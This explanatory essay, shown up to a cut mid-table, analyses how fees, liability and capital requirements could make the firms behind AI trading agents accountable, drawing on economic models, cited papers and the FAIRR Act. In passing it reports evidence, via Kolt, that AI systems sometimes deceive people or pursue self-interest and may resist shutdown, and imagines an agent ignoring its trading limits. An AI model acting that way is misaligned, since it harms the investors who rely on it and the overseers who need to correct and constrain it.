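# Holding developers and operators accountable for AI trading agents through fees, liability and capital requirements

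## Why an AI trading agent cannot be bound by a fund manager's contract

An AI trading agent is a computer program that reads market information, decides what to buy or sell, and places the orders itself. Many recent ones run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program has no salary or savings to lose, so writers on law and finance focus instead on the firms that build and run it. Clients, courts and regulators can hold those firms accountable through fees, damages and capital requirements. Writers who argue for this approach start by comparing the program with a human fund manager, whose conduct investors try to steer by contract.

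### The investor and the fund manager

An investor who hands savings to a fund manager has what economists call a principal-agent problem. The investor (the principal) delegates a task to the manager (the agent), whose interests differ from the investor's and whose conduct the investor cannot fully observe. Because "agent" can also refer to software, "manager" below means the person and "agent" means the program.

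Investors cannot see how much effort a fund manager makes. The manager may spend a month studying a company's accounts, or may just buy whatever other funds are buying. A return of 8% for the year is consistent with either, since luck can easily outweigh diligence over so short a period. *Incentive Contracts*, a paper on the design of management fees, adds that investors do not see the manager's information either, so they cannot check whether a trade made sense when the manager placed it.

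Risk is just as hard to see. A manager can lift returns for years by accepting a small chance of a very large loss, and until the loss happens, the record looks like skill. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, added this to the theory by letting the manager choose the portfolio's risk as well as how hard to work. They found that, under general conditions, the best contract is simply a fixed bonus paid if the return exceeds a threshold.

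That is one example of an incentive contract, an arrangement that ties a party's gains or losses to results or conduct. Fund managers usually work under several such terms, and each depends on an assumption about the person who signs.

The base fee is a yearly percentage of the money under management, charged whether the fund gains or loses. At 1.5%, a fund of $100 million pays $1.5 million a year. The fee affects the manager's conduct indirectly, because dissatisfied clients withdraw their money and the fee shrinks with the fund. This works only if the manager wants the income and expects to be around to collect it.

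A performance fee is a share of investment gains, often a fifth. Contracts frequently add a high-water mark, which, according to *High‐Water Marks and Hedge Fund Management Contracts* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross, 2003), requires the fund to exceed its previous maximum value first. A 20% fee is then 20% of the amount by which the fund's year-end value exceeds its highest earlier value, and otherwise nothing. Suppose a fund starts at $100 million and ends the next four years at $120 million, $90 million, $115 million and $130 million. Ignoring the effect of fees on the fund's value, the manager earns $4 million in the first year and nothing in the second. The manager also earns nothing in the third year, although the fund gained $25 million, because it is still below its old peak. In the fourth year the manager earns $2 million, on the $10 million above the mark. The clause therefore depends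 on the manager wanting money and still being the same manager, with the same record, three years later. One way to game it is to close the fund and open another with a fresh mark.

Many investors also want the manager's own savings in the fund so that the manager shares their losses, since a performance fee gives the manager a share of the gains but leaves the losses with the client. This requirement works only on someone who has wealth to lose and a use for it outside the fund.

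Deferred pay and clawback deal with risks that take time to show. Under deferral, the employer holds back part of a bonus for some years and cancels it if the profits turn out to be illusory. A clawback is a right to take back pay or fees already received if losses or misconduct appear later. Both require a person who cares today about money in four years' time, and a clawback also requires that the firm can find that person and that they have not spent the money. These tools have limits even with human managers. *Delegated Portfolio Management* (Stracca, 2006), a survey of the theory, reviews the manager's limited liability alongside concern for reputation over several periods. A manager cannot repay more than she owns, so some of the discipline has to come from her wish for a long career.

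Dismissal or a regulator's ban from the industry depends on that same wish. Either penalty hurts because a person's name and record follow them to the next job.

Fund contracts also include a mandate, which carries no reward or penalty but restricts what the manager may buy and how much the fund may borrow. Theorists have found that incentive pay cannot work without such restrictions, because a manager who can trade freely can offset the fee's effect within the portfolio. These restrictions are the easiest of the contract's terms to apply to software, since a computer can reject any order above $1 million regardless of the wealth, wishes or identity of whoever sent it.

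### What the program lacks

Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the principal-agent problem still arises when the agent is a program rather than a person. Someone who deploys an AI agent knows little about its abilities beforehand and may struggle to judge its work afterwards. Instructions also leave gaps. A user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform has not specified which platform, customers or methods. The agent may serve interests other than the user's, and it may delegate work to other agents that the user did not choose. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and sanctions work much less well on AI agents than on people.

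A trading agent has no wealth of its own. The money in its account belongs to the user, and the fees go to firms. Some legal scholars have considered making AI programs legal persons with assets to pay damages from. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program which cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A fund manager's contract is meant to solve that same problem, and designers would have created it in the program.

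Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." They maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. Kolt also points to limited but growing evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue something like self-interest, including by deceiving people. This evidence does little to make the fund manager's contract work for an AI agent. A bonus works because the employer knows roughly what the employee wants and can give or withhold it. An employer cannot use a tendency that appears unpredictably in testing this way, and the tendency is itself a risk to guard against.

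The least obvious gap is that an AI agent lacks a continuing identity. A developer can run any number of copies of one trained model at once, so a user who "dismisses" an agent after a bad month has only closed one session of a model that goes on trading in other accounts. The prospect of dismissal disciplines the human traders who remain, but it has no such effect on software. Dismissal can therefore only remove an agent, and Kolt notes that even this may be costly where the agent does high-stakes work or can resist a shutdown.

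Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem, because human agents do harm largely through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often do harm through incompetence, especially on tasks unlike those in their training data. For trading, this is at least half right, since no bonus will stop a program from misreading an instruction or acting on a stale price. But motive and competence are hard to separate fully. Incentives also make people more competent, because they study harder when the result matters to them. And an AI agent can trade competently towards a badly chosen goal, which is neither greed nor lack of skill.

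### Reward in training and payment afterwards

Badly chosen goals usually come from training, where "reward" has a technical meaning. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model attempts a task and a person or program scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is the score used in this adjustment, not something the model owns and could save, spend or forfeit.

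An AI trading agent's weights normally stay fixed after training. If the agent then makes $5,000 in a customer's account, the broker credits the customer and the firms send their bills, but the weights don't change. A loss or a fine doesn't change them either. Payment after deployment can still affect the agent indirectly, but somebody at a firm has to decide to feed trading results into the next round of training or to mention money in the agent's instructions, where the words may alter what it does. Lemley and Casey make the same point in a passage that Kolt cites, arguing that a penalty deters a robot only if its cost is included in the algorithm.

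Training an agent on results raises a familiar problem, because designers score what they can measure, which is only a proxy for what they want. Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online business profitably but by ethically dubious means, which are harder to measure than profit. An agent trained on trading profit alone would have much the same defect as a manager on a performance fee alone, except that training shapes how the agent behaves, while the fee only gives the manager an incentive.

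### Who holds which lever

A trading agent involves four parties, as a product from the American brokerage Robinhood illustrates. Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents on 29 September. A customer names an agent, opens a separate account for it, picks a model and sets a strategy and limits. The customer approves each trade unless she switches that setting off. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) reports seeing a demonstration that offered two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, with instructions that could be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

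| Party | In Robinhood Agents | Levers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the firm that trains the model | OpenAI or Anthropic | Training and testing of the model; release and withdrawal of versions |
| Operator: the firm that turns the model into a trading agent and runs it with its own or clients' money | Robinhood | Tools, data, standing instructions and default settings |
| Broker: the regulated firm through which orders reach the market | Robinhood's brokerage subsidiary | Which accounts the agent can trade in; which orders go through; cutting off access |
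| User: the account holder who authorises the agent | The customer | Choice of model, strategy, money in the account, trade limits, approvals |

Separate firms do not always fill these roles. Inside the app, one corporate group is both operator and broker. Since May, customers have also been able to connect outside agents, and Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains how to connect Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, among others. In these cases the customer assembles the agent, and it is hard to identify any firm as the operator. More than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for such agents by late September.

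A company can also have some control over an agent without accepting a duty to use it. The disclosures in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* state that the company does not control, supervise or monitor third-party agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders. Yet Robinhood sets the limits on an outside agent's access, allowing it to read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but trade in only one. Its support staff can also compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. How far such disclaimers hold up in law is a separate question.

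Roberts reports that customers pay the standard rate per token (a fragment of text that the model processes), apart from a free introductory offer on one model. Revenue from the models therefore grows with how much the agent computes, whether or not its trades make money. The developer can retrain the model and the customer cannot, but the customer bears the trading losses. The developer has little beyond its reputation at stake in any customer's return.

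### From the firm's stake to the agent's conduct

The view examined here is that shifting some of those losses onto the firms would make the agents behave better. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the blog of the CFA Institute, a professional body for the investment industry, gives a version of this view. It argues that the decision that matters is the trade itself when a human trades, but the design of the system when an autonomous system does, including its thresholds, constraints and rules for calling in a human. It holds the institution responsible for that design. Kolt makes a similar legal argument, proposing that developers, operators and users be liable according to their ability to prevent harm and their resources to remedy it.

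Both arguments are about who should be held responsible for the agent. Whether holding someone responsible changes the agent's behavior is a separate question, and the link is less direct than with a human trader. A bank fined for a trader's misconduct can pass the incentive on by cutting the trader's bonus. A firm using an AI agent has no such person to pass the incentive to, so it has to engineer the agent to behave differently.

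Transmission, the change in an agent's conduct that follows from a change in the firm's stake, therefore has two links. One runs from the stake to the firm's effort, or care: what it spends on testing, training, monitoring and limits. The other runs from that effort to the agent's conduct. If s is the stake, c the care and h the harm to be expected from the agent, then

dh/ds = (dc/ds) × (dh/dc)

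and the product is close to zero if either factor is. Suppose another $10 million of possible damages leads a firm to spend $1 million more on testing, and the testing lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure from 3% to 2.9%. The stake has moved the firm and barely touched the agent. The reverse can happen too, when a firm could halve the danger with a cap on order size and does not bother, because its customers carry the loss. A badly designed rule can even turn the effort link negative. Kolt cites Oliver's warning that if liability depends on how much control an operator exercises, operators can escape it by controlling less.

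If the firm deploys the agent at all, some chance of harm will probably remain however much care it takes. The size of this residual risk matters a great deal here, because a larger stake cannot reduce it through greater care.

Different kinds of evidence bear on the link from a firm's stake to its effort and the link from that effort to the agent's conduct. Economic theory can derive how much effort a firm would make to prevent harm under a given stake, but it usually assumes, without testing, that the effort reduces harm. Laws, contracts and disclosures establish what stake each party has on paper. Experiments on language-model agents can measure how training, instructions and limits affect conduct. They inform the second link, since generally no firm's money is at risk. Cases in which firms lost control of their systems involve both real stakes and real conduct, but so much happens at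 once that it is often hard to tell which link failed.

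## What economic theory says about making the firm liable

Economists who study accident law usually start with a firm that might harm strangers and work out how much it will spend on care to prevent that harm. Strangers are the hard case because they have no contract with the firm, so they cannot pay it extra to be safe. For a trading agent, they include the counterparties to its orders and everyone else invested in the same market. The model takes the effect of care on harm as given.

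### How much a liable firm spends on care

Let e be what the firm spends on care each year, p(e) the yearly probability of an accident, and D the damages the firm owes if one happens. The firm chooses e to minimise

e + p(e) × D

The firm therefore keeps spending on care until the last pound spent saves exactly one pound of expected damages. If D equals the harm done, the firm bears the full cost of that harm, so the level of care that minimises its own costs also minimises society's. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell, 1997) gives this as the usual reason for setting damages equal to harm. Another benefit is that prices come to include the cost of accidents, so customers buy less of a product that does a lot of damage.

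Suppose that an AI trading agent can cause an external loss of £200 million, say through a burst of mistaken orders that moves a market against the other people in it. The numbers here are invented, but they make the mechanism easy to see. With e in millions of pounds, let the yearly probability be

p(e) = 0.5% + 1.5% × 2^(−e)

If the firm spends nothing on care, the risk is 2%. Of this, 0.5 percentage points are residual risk, which no spending can remove. Each additional £1 million spent on care halves what is left of the other 1.5 points.

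A firm that owes nothing for accidents spends nothing on care, and other people bear an expected loss of £4 million a year. A firm that owes the full £200 million minimises the sum of care and expected damages, e + 1 + 3 × 2^(−e). The minimum is where 2^(−e) = 1/(3 ln 2), or about 0.48, so the firm spends about £1.06 million on care. The risk falls to about 1.22% and expected damages to about £2.44 million. Care and damages total about £3.5 million a year, so the firm deploys the agent only if it earns more than that after its other costs. Full liability therefore gives the firm a reason not to run an agent that earns £2 million a year, which is the better outcome because care and accidents would cost more than the agent earns.

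The same calculation at other levels of damages gives these results:

| Damages owed if the loss occurs | Yearly care | Yearly risk | Yearly earnings needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | 2.00% | £0 |
| £50m | £0 | 2.00% | £1.0m |
| £100m | £0.06m | 1.94% | £2.0m |
| £200m | £1.06m | 1.22% | £3.5m |
| £400m | £2.06m | 0.86% | £5.5m |
| £800m | £3.06m | 0.68% | £8.5m |
| £1,600m | £4.06m | 0.59% | £13.5m |

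From £200 million upwards, each doubling of damages leads the firm to spend another £1 million on care, which halves the risk that care can still remove. The total risk approaches 0.5% but never falls below it. Meanwhile, the firm expects to pay more and more for accidents it cannot prevent. At damages of £1,600 million, it expects to pay £8 million a year for those accidents and only about £1.4 million for accidents that more care could prevent. So beyond a certain point, more liability reduces harm mainly by discouraging the firm from deploying the agent. That may be what society wants if the agent does little good, but damages that exceed the harm also discourage firms from deploying worthwhile agents. For example, an agent that earns £4 million a year covers the full cost of its accidents, but a firm facing damages of £400 million would still abandon it.

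The low end of the table is less familiar but may be more relevant in practice. At damages of £50 million, the first pound spent on care saves the firm only about 52p, so the firm spends nothing until damages pass about £96 million. A firm that expects to pay for less than half of the loss therefore takes no more care than if it expected to pay for none of it. The sharpness of this cut-off depends on the formula. Shavell avoids it by assuming that the first bit of care costs almost nothing. That is plausible for setting an order limit in existing software, but implausible for building a realistic test market.

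Firms may well expect to pay for less than the whole loss, because a market disturbance spreads small losses over many people who may never learn whose orders caused them. If there is an even chance that nobody sues, a £200 million liability gives the firm the same incentive as a certain liability of £100 million, and its spending on care drops from £1.06 million to about £60,000. Courts could restore the original incentive by awarding more than the harm, in this case £400 million. The state could also tax the risky activity, but Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that it should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the incentive lost when victims don't sue. A tax requires the state to estimate expected harm beforehand, whereas liability requires only that the injurer pay for harm that has occurred. This is an advantage of liability for AI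 agents, since nobody has a good estimate of p(e) for them.

The firm itself still has to estimate p(e), however, and different errors have different effects. How much it spends on care depends on how quickly the risk falls with spending, so a firm that believes the residual risk is 0.1% when it is really 0.5% still spends £1.06 million. But it thinks that deployment costs £2.7 million a year instead of £3.5 million, so it will run agents that it should not. Liability corrects this error only after accidents happen, which could take decades when the yearly risk is around 1%. The example also assumes that the firm can pay for any harm it causes, and a firm that cannot has less reason to take care.

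### Strict liability and negligence compared

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, a court decides how much care the firm should have taken, and the firm pays only if it took less.

Suppose the court sets due care at the £1.06 million that minimises total cost. A firm that spends this much owes no damages. A firm that spends slightly less also bears the expected damages, for a total of about £3.5 million. Firms will therefore spend the £1.06 million, and the risk is again 1.22%. If everyone has good information, the two rules produce the same level of care.

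Negligence can produce more care than strict liability when the firm expects to pay only part of the loss. Shavell notes that an actor has a stronger motive to take care under negligence, because meeting the standard removes all liability. In the example, a firm that expects to pay just £53 million of the £200 million would still meet the standard, since a 2% chance of losing £53 million costs it as much as compliance. The same firm would spend nothing on care under strict liability.

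Strict liability gives firms better incentives than negligence when they decide whether and how widely to deploy an agent. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care does not pay for the remaining £2.44 million of expected loss, so it runs any agent that earns more than £1.06 million. Agents that earn between £1.06 million and £3.5 million do more harm than good, but the rule does not discourage firms from running them, or from running copies in ten markets when only two would be worth the risk. This weakness grows with the residual risk, because a careful firm pays for the resulting accidents only under strict liability.

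Under strict liability, the injured party must show that the agent caused the loss and how large it was. Under negligence, someone must also show what reasonable care would have been and that the firm fell short of it. To set the standard at £1.06 million, the court would have to know p(e), which the firm itself may not know. If the court sets it at £500,000, the firm spends £500,000 and leaves the risk at about 1.56%. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to improve both its order limits and its training data, but courts judging negligence are likely to look at the kinds of care that leave records. A lawyer can find out whether the firm installed a limit on order size, but will find it much harder to judge whether it chose good training data.

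Most legal scholars who write about AI liability have preferred rules stricter than negligence. But Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which the newer trading agents run.

Ramakrishnan argues that a strictly liable firm may withhold an AI system whose total benefits exceed its total costs, because the firm compares the harm with its own earnings and ignores benefits to other people. Suppose an agent earns its firm £3 million, saves other investors £1 million by narrowing the gap between buying and selling prices, and causes £3.5 million of harm. The firm switches it off, even though its total benefits of £4 million exceed the harm. The argument is good for models that teach or help doctors,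 but weaker for trading, where part of what an agent earns is often what somebody else lost. If an agent's earnings exceed its public benefit, society loses less than the firm does when the agent isn't deployed.

Ramakrishnan also raises the problem of misuse and later modification. A model that teaches programming well may teach a novice enough to steal from a crypto wallet, and it seems wrong to make the developer pay merely for having released it. Similarly, a university might carelessly retrain a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient might be harmed by a wrong diagnosis. The university may rightly owe damages, but the developer probably should not unless it had reason to suspect carelessness. Foundation models have so many uses that developers cannot foresee all the harms that may result or easily insure against them. This objection is much weaker for an operator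 that has turned a general model into a trading agent, because the operator knows what the product is for, who will use it and roughly how it can fail.

Current American negligence law would leave some gaps, and Ramakrishnan proposes to fill two of them. One is that injured people may find it expensive to prove what a developer did wrong inside its own laboratories. Ramakrishnan would let a jury find for them based only on the fact that the model clearly malfunctioned, and mentions a bolder version in which the developer must then prove that it was careful. That would bring negligence close to strict liability on the question of proof.

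The other gap matters more for trading, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances, and nearly every loss from a trading agent is purely economic. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer after its developer has been careless, where nobody is liable to the consumer. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty of care not to release agents whose acts would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. This would cover a trading agent that manipulates prices but not one that floods a market with unintentional errors, though the second might come under Ramakrishnan's complementary proposal, a duty based on the clear safety expectations of consumers and third parties. Without some such duty, D in the example is zero for many of the people harmed, however careless the firm has been.

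A developer that investigates new risks creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan considers this effect of liability perverse, and changing the liability rule would not remove it. An internal report that an agent sometimes ignores its trading limits helps the engineers, but plaintiffs' lawyers can later use it too. So liability can discourage testing and disclosure, which are forms of care. The standard model misses this because it treats care as a single sum of money. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough, and that regulators or neutral experts need powers to check developers' work before harm occurs.

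### An employee with little to lose

In the standard model, the firm chooses the level of care directly. In practice, much of the care is up to employees, and Shavell's 1997 article is about what happens when the firm can barely penalise them. Usually the harshest penalty available is dismissal, which is tiny compared with the harm some employees can cause. Shavell's example is a nuclear power plant operator who might earn $50,000 a year and could cause hundreds of millions of dollars in injuries.

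The firm in Shavell's model cannot see how careful the employee is. It can only pay one wage if there is no accident and a lower one if there is, and the lower wage cannot fall below zero because the employee has no assets. The employee's care depends on the gap between the two. The firm, which is strictly liable, sets the wages to minimise its payroll plus its expected damages. How care responds to damages then depends on two thresholds:

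- Up to the lower threshold, the firm cuts the wage after an accident by the full amount of the damages. The employee faces the same loss as the firm and takes the right care.
- Between the thresholds, the accident wage has already reached zero and the gap cannot widen unless the firm raises ordinary pay, which is not yet worth its while. Care stays where it was, however much damages rise within this range.
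- Above the higher threshold, the firm pays more than the market wage so that the employee has more to lose. Care rises again but remains below the level that the firm would choose if it could control care directly.

Surprisingly, raising the penalty within the middle range does not change the firm's conduct. At the lower threshold, an accident saves the firm as much in wages as it costs in damages, so the firm gains nothing from preventing one more accident. Slightly above that threshold, the gain is still too small to justify higher pay for everyone.

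Above the range, the firm chooses a different wage from the one that is best for society. The plant might raise the operator's pay to $70,000 because the additional care saves it more than $20,000 in expected liability. That $20,000 is a cost to the firm, but for society it is only a transfer from the firm to the operator, and the best wage for society might be $120,000. Setting damages above the harm would push pay closer to that level. But higher pay also raises the price of electricity above its social cost, which is a reason to set damages below the harm. Shavell shows that either effect can be larger.

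Shavell concludes that damages equal to harm are probably still the best policy in most cases. To adjust damages correctly, the state would need to know how the employee's care affects the probability of an accident and how customers respond to prices, whereas it needs to know only the harm to set ordinary damages. In a real firm, the wrong level of damages would also distort decisions about equipment and the incentives of other employees, which are otherwise adequate.

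Like the plant operator, an AI trading agent has no money to pay damages and can cause losses far larger than any sanction it could face. The agent is the extreme case in one respect, because the firm can at least raise the operator's wage, while a wage does not influence the agent. If Shavell's model contained only the firm and an employee like this, damages would have no effect on care, however high they were set.

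The comparison is misleading because it assumes that firms can take no direct action on safety. Shavell adopts this assumption for simplicity and drops it in the closing remarks. It is nearly the reverse of the truth for software, since the firm can retrain the agent, rewrite its instructions, cap its orders or run it through a simulated crash ten thousand times, none of which is possible with a plant operator. The firm can also read the agent's logs, although these are an imperfect guide to what the agent will do next. The agent therefore has more in common with the equipment in Shavell's closing remarks than with the employee, and damages for equipment should equal the harm. The reason for setting damages below harm also disappears, because the price includes no inflated wage. Where the firm's control of the agent fails, the failure counts as residual risk in the model, and the firm cannot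 reduce that risk by paying a bonus.

Shavell's problem still applies to the people who build the agent. An engineer who enters the wrong order limit may cost the firm £200 million but can lose only their job. The firm's liability can affect the agent only through these employees, so the wage analysis applies fully to them.

### Which firm should pay

The plant has one owner, whereas a developer and an operator may both have shaped a trading agent. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, which correspond to operators. The AI model reduces the operators' production costs but sometimes causes accidents, which cost them money in penalties and lost reputation. At first, only the operators bear the costs of accidents.

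Events in Tsoy's model happen in a fixed order. The developer decides how much to invest in safety training. Each operator then bargains with it over an access fee, decides on safety training of its own, and finally decides how much to produce. Safety investment means data for training. If the developer collects n units and an operator k, the operator's accident cost for each unit it produces is

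b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where b measures how much the accidents cost, β how quickly training reduces them, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, how well the developer's general training carries over to the operator's task. There is also a cost, a, that includes whatever accidents remain after perfect training. It plays the part of the residual risk in the £200 million example.

In this model, each operator has a target level of safety and makes up the difference between that target and what the developer supplies. If the developer does a little more, the operators do a little less, and the total stays the same. The total rises only when the developer does so much that the operators stop investing. Competition makes operators fairly diligent, because an operator with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Tsoy finds that operators generally invest more in safety than would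 maximise the industry's total profits.

The developer may invest too little. Its training benefits every operator, but it pays for the training before it negotiates with them, and they keep part of the gain. Suppose that operators also invest, that the developer charges flat subscriptions and has equal bargaining power with each operator, and that ρ is one half. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The operators would all be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they bargain separately. Per-token fees worsen the underinvestment, because they raise the cost of each use and leave the developer with a smaller share of the benefit. Robinhood's customers pay for their agents' models per token, though the terms between Robinhood and the developers may differ.

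Tsoy examines developer liability in an appendix and finds that its effect depends on whether the liability is new. If the law only moves part of an existing liability from the operators to the developer, safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same, because the developer raises its access fees by enough to cover what it now expects to pay. In the £200 million example, an operator that already owes the whole sum would pay £100 million less after an accident and correspondingly more for access every year.

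Liability for losses that neither firm previously bore has mixed effects. It gives both firms more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces output and therefore the return on safety. In Tsoy's algebra, investment rises or falls with the product of the profit margin and the accident cost that training can reduce. With a margin of 0.6 and a reducible cost of 0.02, the product is 0.012. Liability that adds 0.01 to the reducible cost and takes 0.01 from the margin raises the product to 0.0177, so investment rises. Liability mostly for accidents that training cannot prevent might add 0.002 to the reducible cost and take 0.1 from the margin, which lowers the product to 0.011, so investment falls. The residual risk can therefore reduce care in a supply chain, whereas in the single-firm example it affected only the decision to deploy.

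Fees cancel out a transfer of liability only under strong conditions. Tsoy's result assumes that the developer and operator can bargain over the operator's safety effort as well as the fee, so their contract can require whatever care suits them jointly. A bank might negotiate such a contract with a developer, but a customer who connects Claude or ChatGPT to a brokerage account accepts standard terms, and the developer has little chance to check that customer's precautions. Where such bargaining is impossible, it matters which of them pays first.

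A more basic limitation for trading is that Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers smaller errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, whose frequency falls smoothly as training data grow. Accidents rise in proportion to use, and their cost stays small relative to the business. This describes a trading agent that misreads one customer's instructions quite well, but not a £200 million loss in one afternoon, particularly if several agents running on the same AI model make the same mistake together. Tsoy also assumes that the operators are alike and, when considering regulation, that enforcement is perfect.

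Within those limits, Tsoy finds that rules requiring a minimum level of safety from either the developer or the operators never reduce total investment, though strict ones may drive firms out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one developer and one operator, weak regulation could lower safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining. Because there are few models and their results differ, the direction of the effect should count as unsettled.

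### The dispute over the FAIRR Act

The U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act, which Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced that December, would have changed the main federal statute on securities trading. It would have treated anyone who "deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model, directly or indirectly, as having done what the model did, with whatever intention or carelessness a securities offence requires, unless the person had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Written policies that the firm maintained and enforced could count as such steps. A separate clause would have barred developers from using contracts to escape liability for design defects that led to securities violations.

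Operators plainly deploy models. It is debatable whether a developer "causes" a model to be deployed by selling access to it, but the bill's critics read it that way. In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues mainly that liability should fall on the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A brokerage that uses a general model has a compliance department and knows securities law. Even an individual user can get advice on one plan for less than a developer would spend guarding against every violation users might commit.

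Solowey adds that developers are attractive targets because they are rich and well known, so they would regularly pay for wrongs their customers committed. Product liability in most American states covers injuries to people and property but not purely economic loss, a gap that Ramakrishnan wants to close. Private fraud claims under securities law require an intention to deceive, which the bill would presume.

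Requiring intent, as that last objection would, leaves no one liable when an autonomous agent manipulates a price without the customer or any firm intending it. The firms then have no financial incentive to prevent a repeat. Solowey also reports that Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the bill as strict liability. Its text is closer to negligence, apparently with the burden of proof on the defendant. In the £200 million example, a firm that could show £1.06 million of sensible precautions would owe nothing, so the bill would do little to discourage deployments that were careful but not worth their risk.

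The main reply to Solowey is that liability should fall on whoever has control. Kolt, for example, proposes dividing it among developers, operators and users according to their ability to prevent harm. Solowey's argument works best when a user sets out to break the law and the model merely helps. It is much weaker when a customer gives a one-line instruction and the agent picks the trades, because the customer has no particular plan to take advice on. The developer is also sometimes the one who can take the cheapest precaution. Suppose ten operators each run an agent like the one in the example, and £3 million of further training by the developer would lower the yearly risk at each by 0.3 percentage points. That would save £600,000 in expected losses per operator, or £6 million in all. No single operator would pay £3 million to save £600,000, and only the developer can carry out the training.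 A cap on order size, by contrast, costs an operator almost nothing, and a developer that never sees the orders cannot impose one.

So the test of cheapest prevention, which Solowey uses against developer liability, supports some of it when applied to each precaution separately. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar position by another route, rejecting both strict liability for everything a user does with a model and the common industry view that developers should owe nothing for foreseeable misuse. The test has to refer to the control a firm could have exercised. Otherwise, as Oliver warned, firms could reduce their liability by supervising less. The bill's ban on waivers would also achieve less than it seems to wherever Tsoy's result holds, because a developer that cannot disclaim a liability can still charge for it.

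Warner and Kennedy reintroduced the bill in August 2026 as the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), and it went to the Banking Committee. According to PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a legislation-tracking service's summary, the new version would require the SEC to write rules within 180 days on how market participants govern AI, covering testing, monitoring, human oversight, permissions and limits on use. It would also make clear that using AI does not excuse a breach of securities law. Rules of this kind prescribe the care a firm must take, whereas liability for damages lets the firm decide how much care to take and in what form. The SEC's rules would apply to issuers, brokers, dealers and exchanges' self-regulatory bodies. They would not apply to developers, so they would affect them mainly through what their customers in finance demand and are willing to pay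 for.

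## Capital requirements, bonds and insurance in theory

Damages deter a firm only up to the amount it could pay. The calculations so far assumed that the firm running the trading agent could pay £200 million after an accident. A small trading firm could not, and would go bankrupt instead. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages it might owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how such a firm behaves.

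### A firm that cannot pay for the harm

In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has the same financial incentive as someone who might cause $30,000 of harm, because neither can lose more than $30,000. Let y be the firm's capital, meaning the owners' money in the business after its ordinary debts, and let h be the harm. With e and p(e) again standing for care and the yearly probability of an accident, a strictly liable firm minimises

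e + p(e) × min(y, h)

Limited capital therefore reduces care just as lower damages did in the £200 million example. The firm spends nothing on care until it has about £96 million to lose. At £150 million it spends about £640,000, which leaves the yearly risk at 1.46%, and it spends the full £1.06 million only when it has £200 million to lose.

Thin capital also makes the firm too willing to deploy agents. If it holds £50 million and takes no care, it expects to pay £1 million a year for accidents that do £4 million of expected harm. It therefore runs any agent that earns more than £1 million a year, although running one this carelessly is worthwhile only if it earns more than the £4 million of harm.

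A trading firm usually also loses money on its own mistaken orders, as the American broker Knight Capital did in 2012. Suppose a firm with £150 million loses £100 million on its own positions during an accident. It still loses everything it has, so it has the same reason to take care as it would without those trading losses. But the people it harmed recover only £50 million instead of £150 million. A capital requirement can therefore deter carelessness effectively and still leave too little money to compensate victims.

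### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

A firm that expects to pay only part of the loss it causes has more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Shavell found that this also holds when the firm lacks the money to pay in full. In the £200 million example, a firm with £60 million would meet the legal standard of care under negligence but spend nothing on care under strict liability.

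Ramakrishnan uses this result against strict liability for AI developers. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. The developer loses everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the developer might persuade a jury that it had been careful by pointing to its choice of the safer release. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can then tell its managers that following best practice offers some protection against ruin.

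Ramakrishnan gives a second example with enough numbers to test the argument. A developer with $5 billion of assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Programme | Cost | Risk | Cost to the firm under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
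| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

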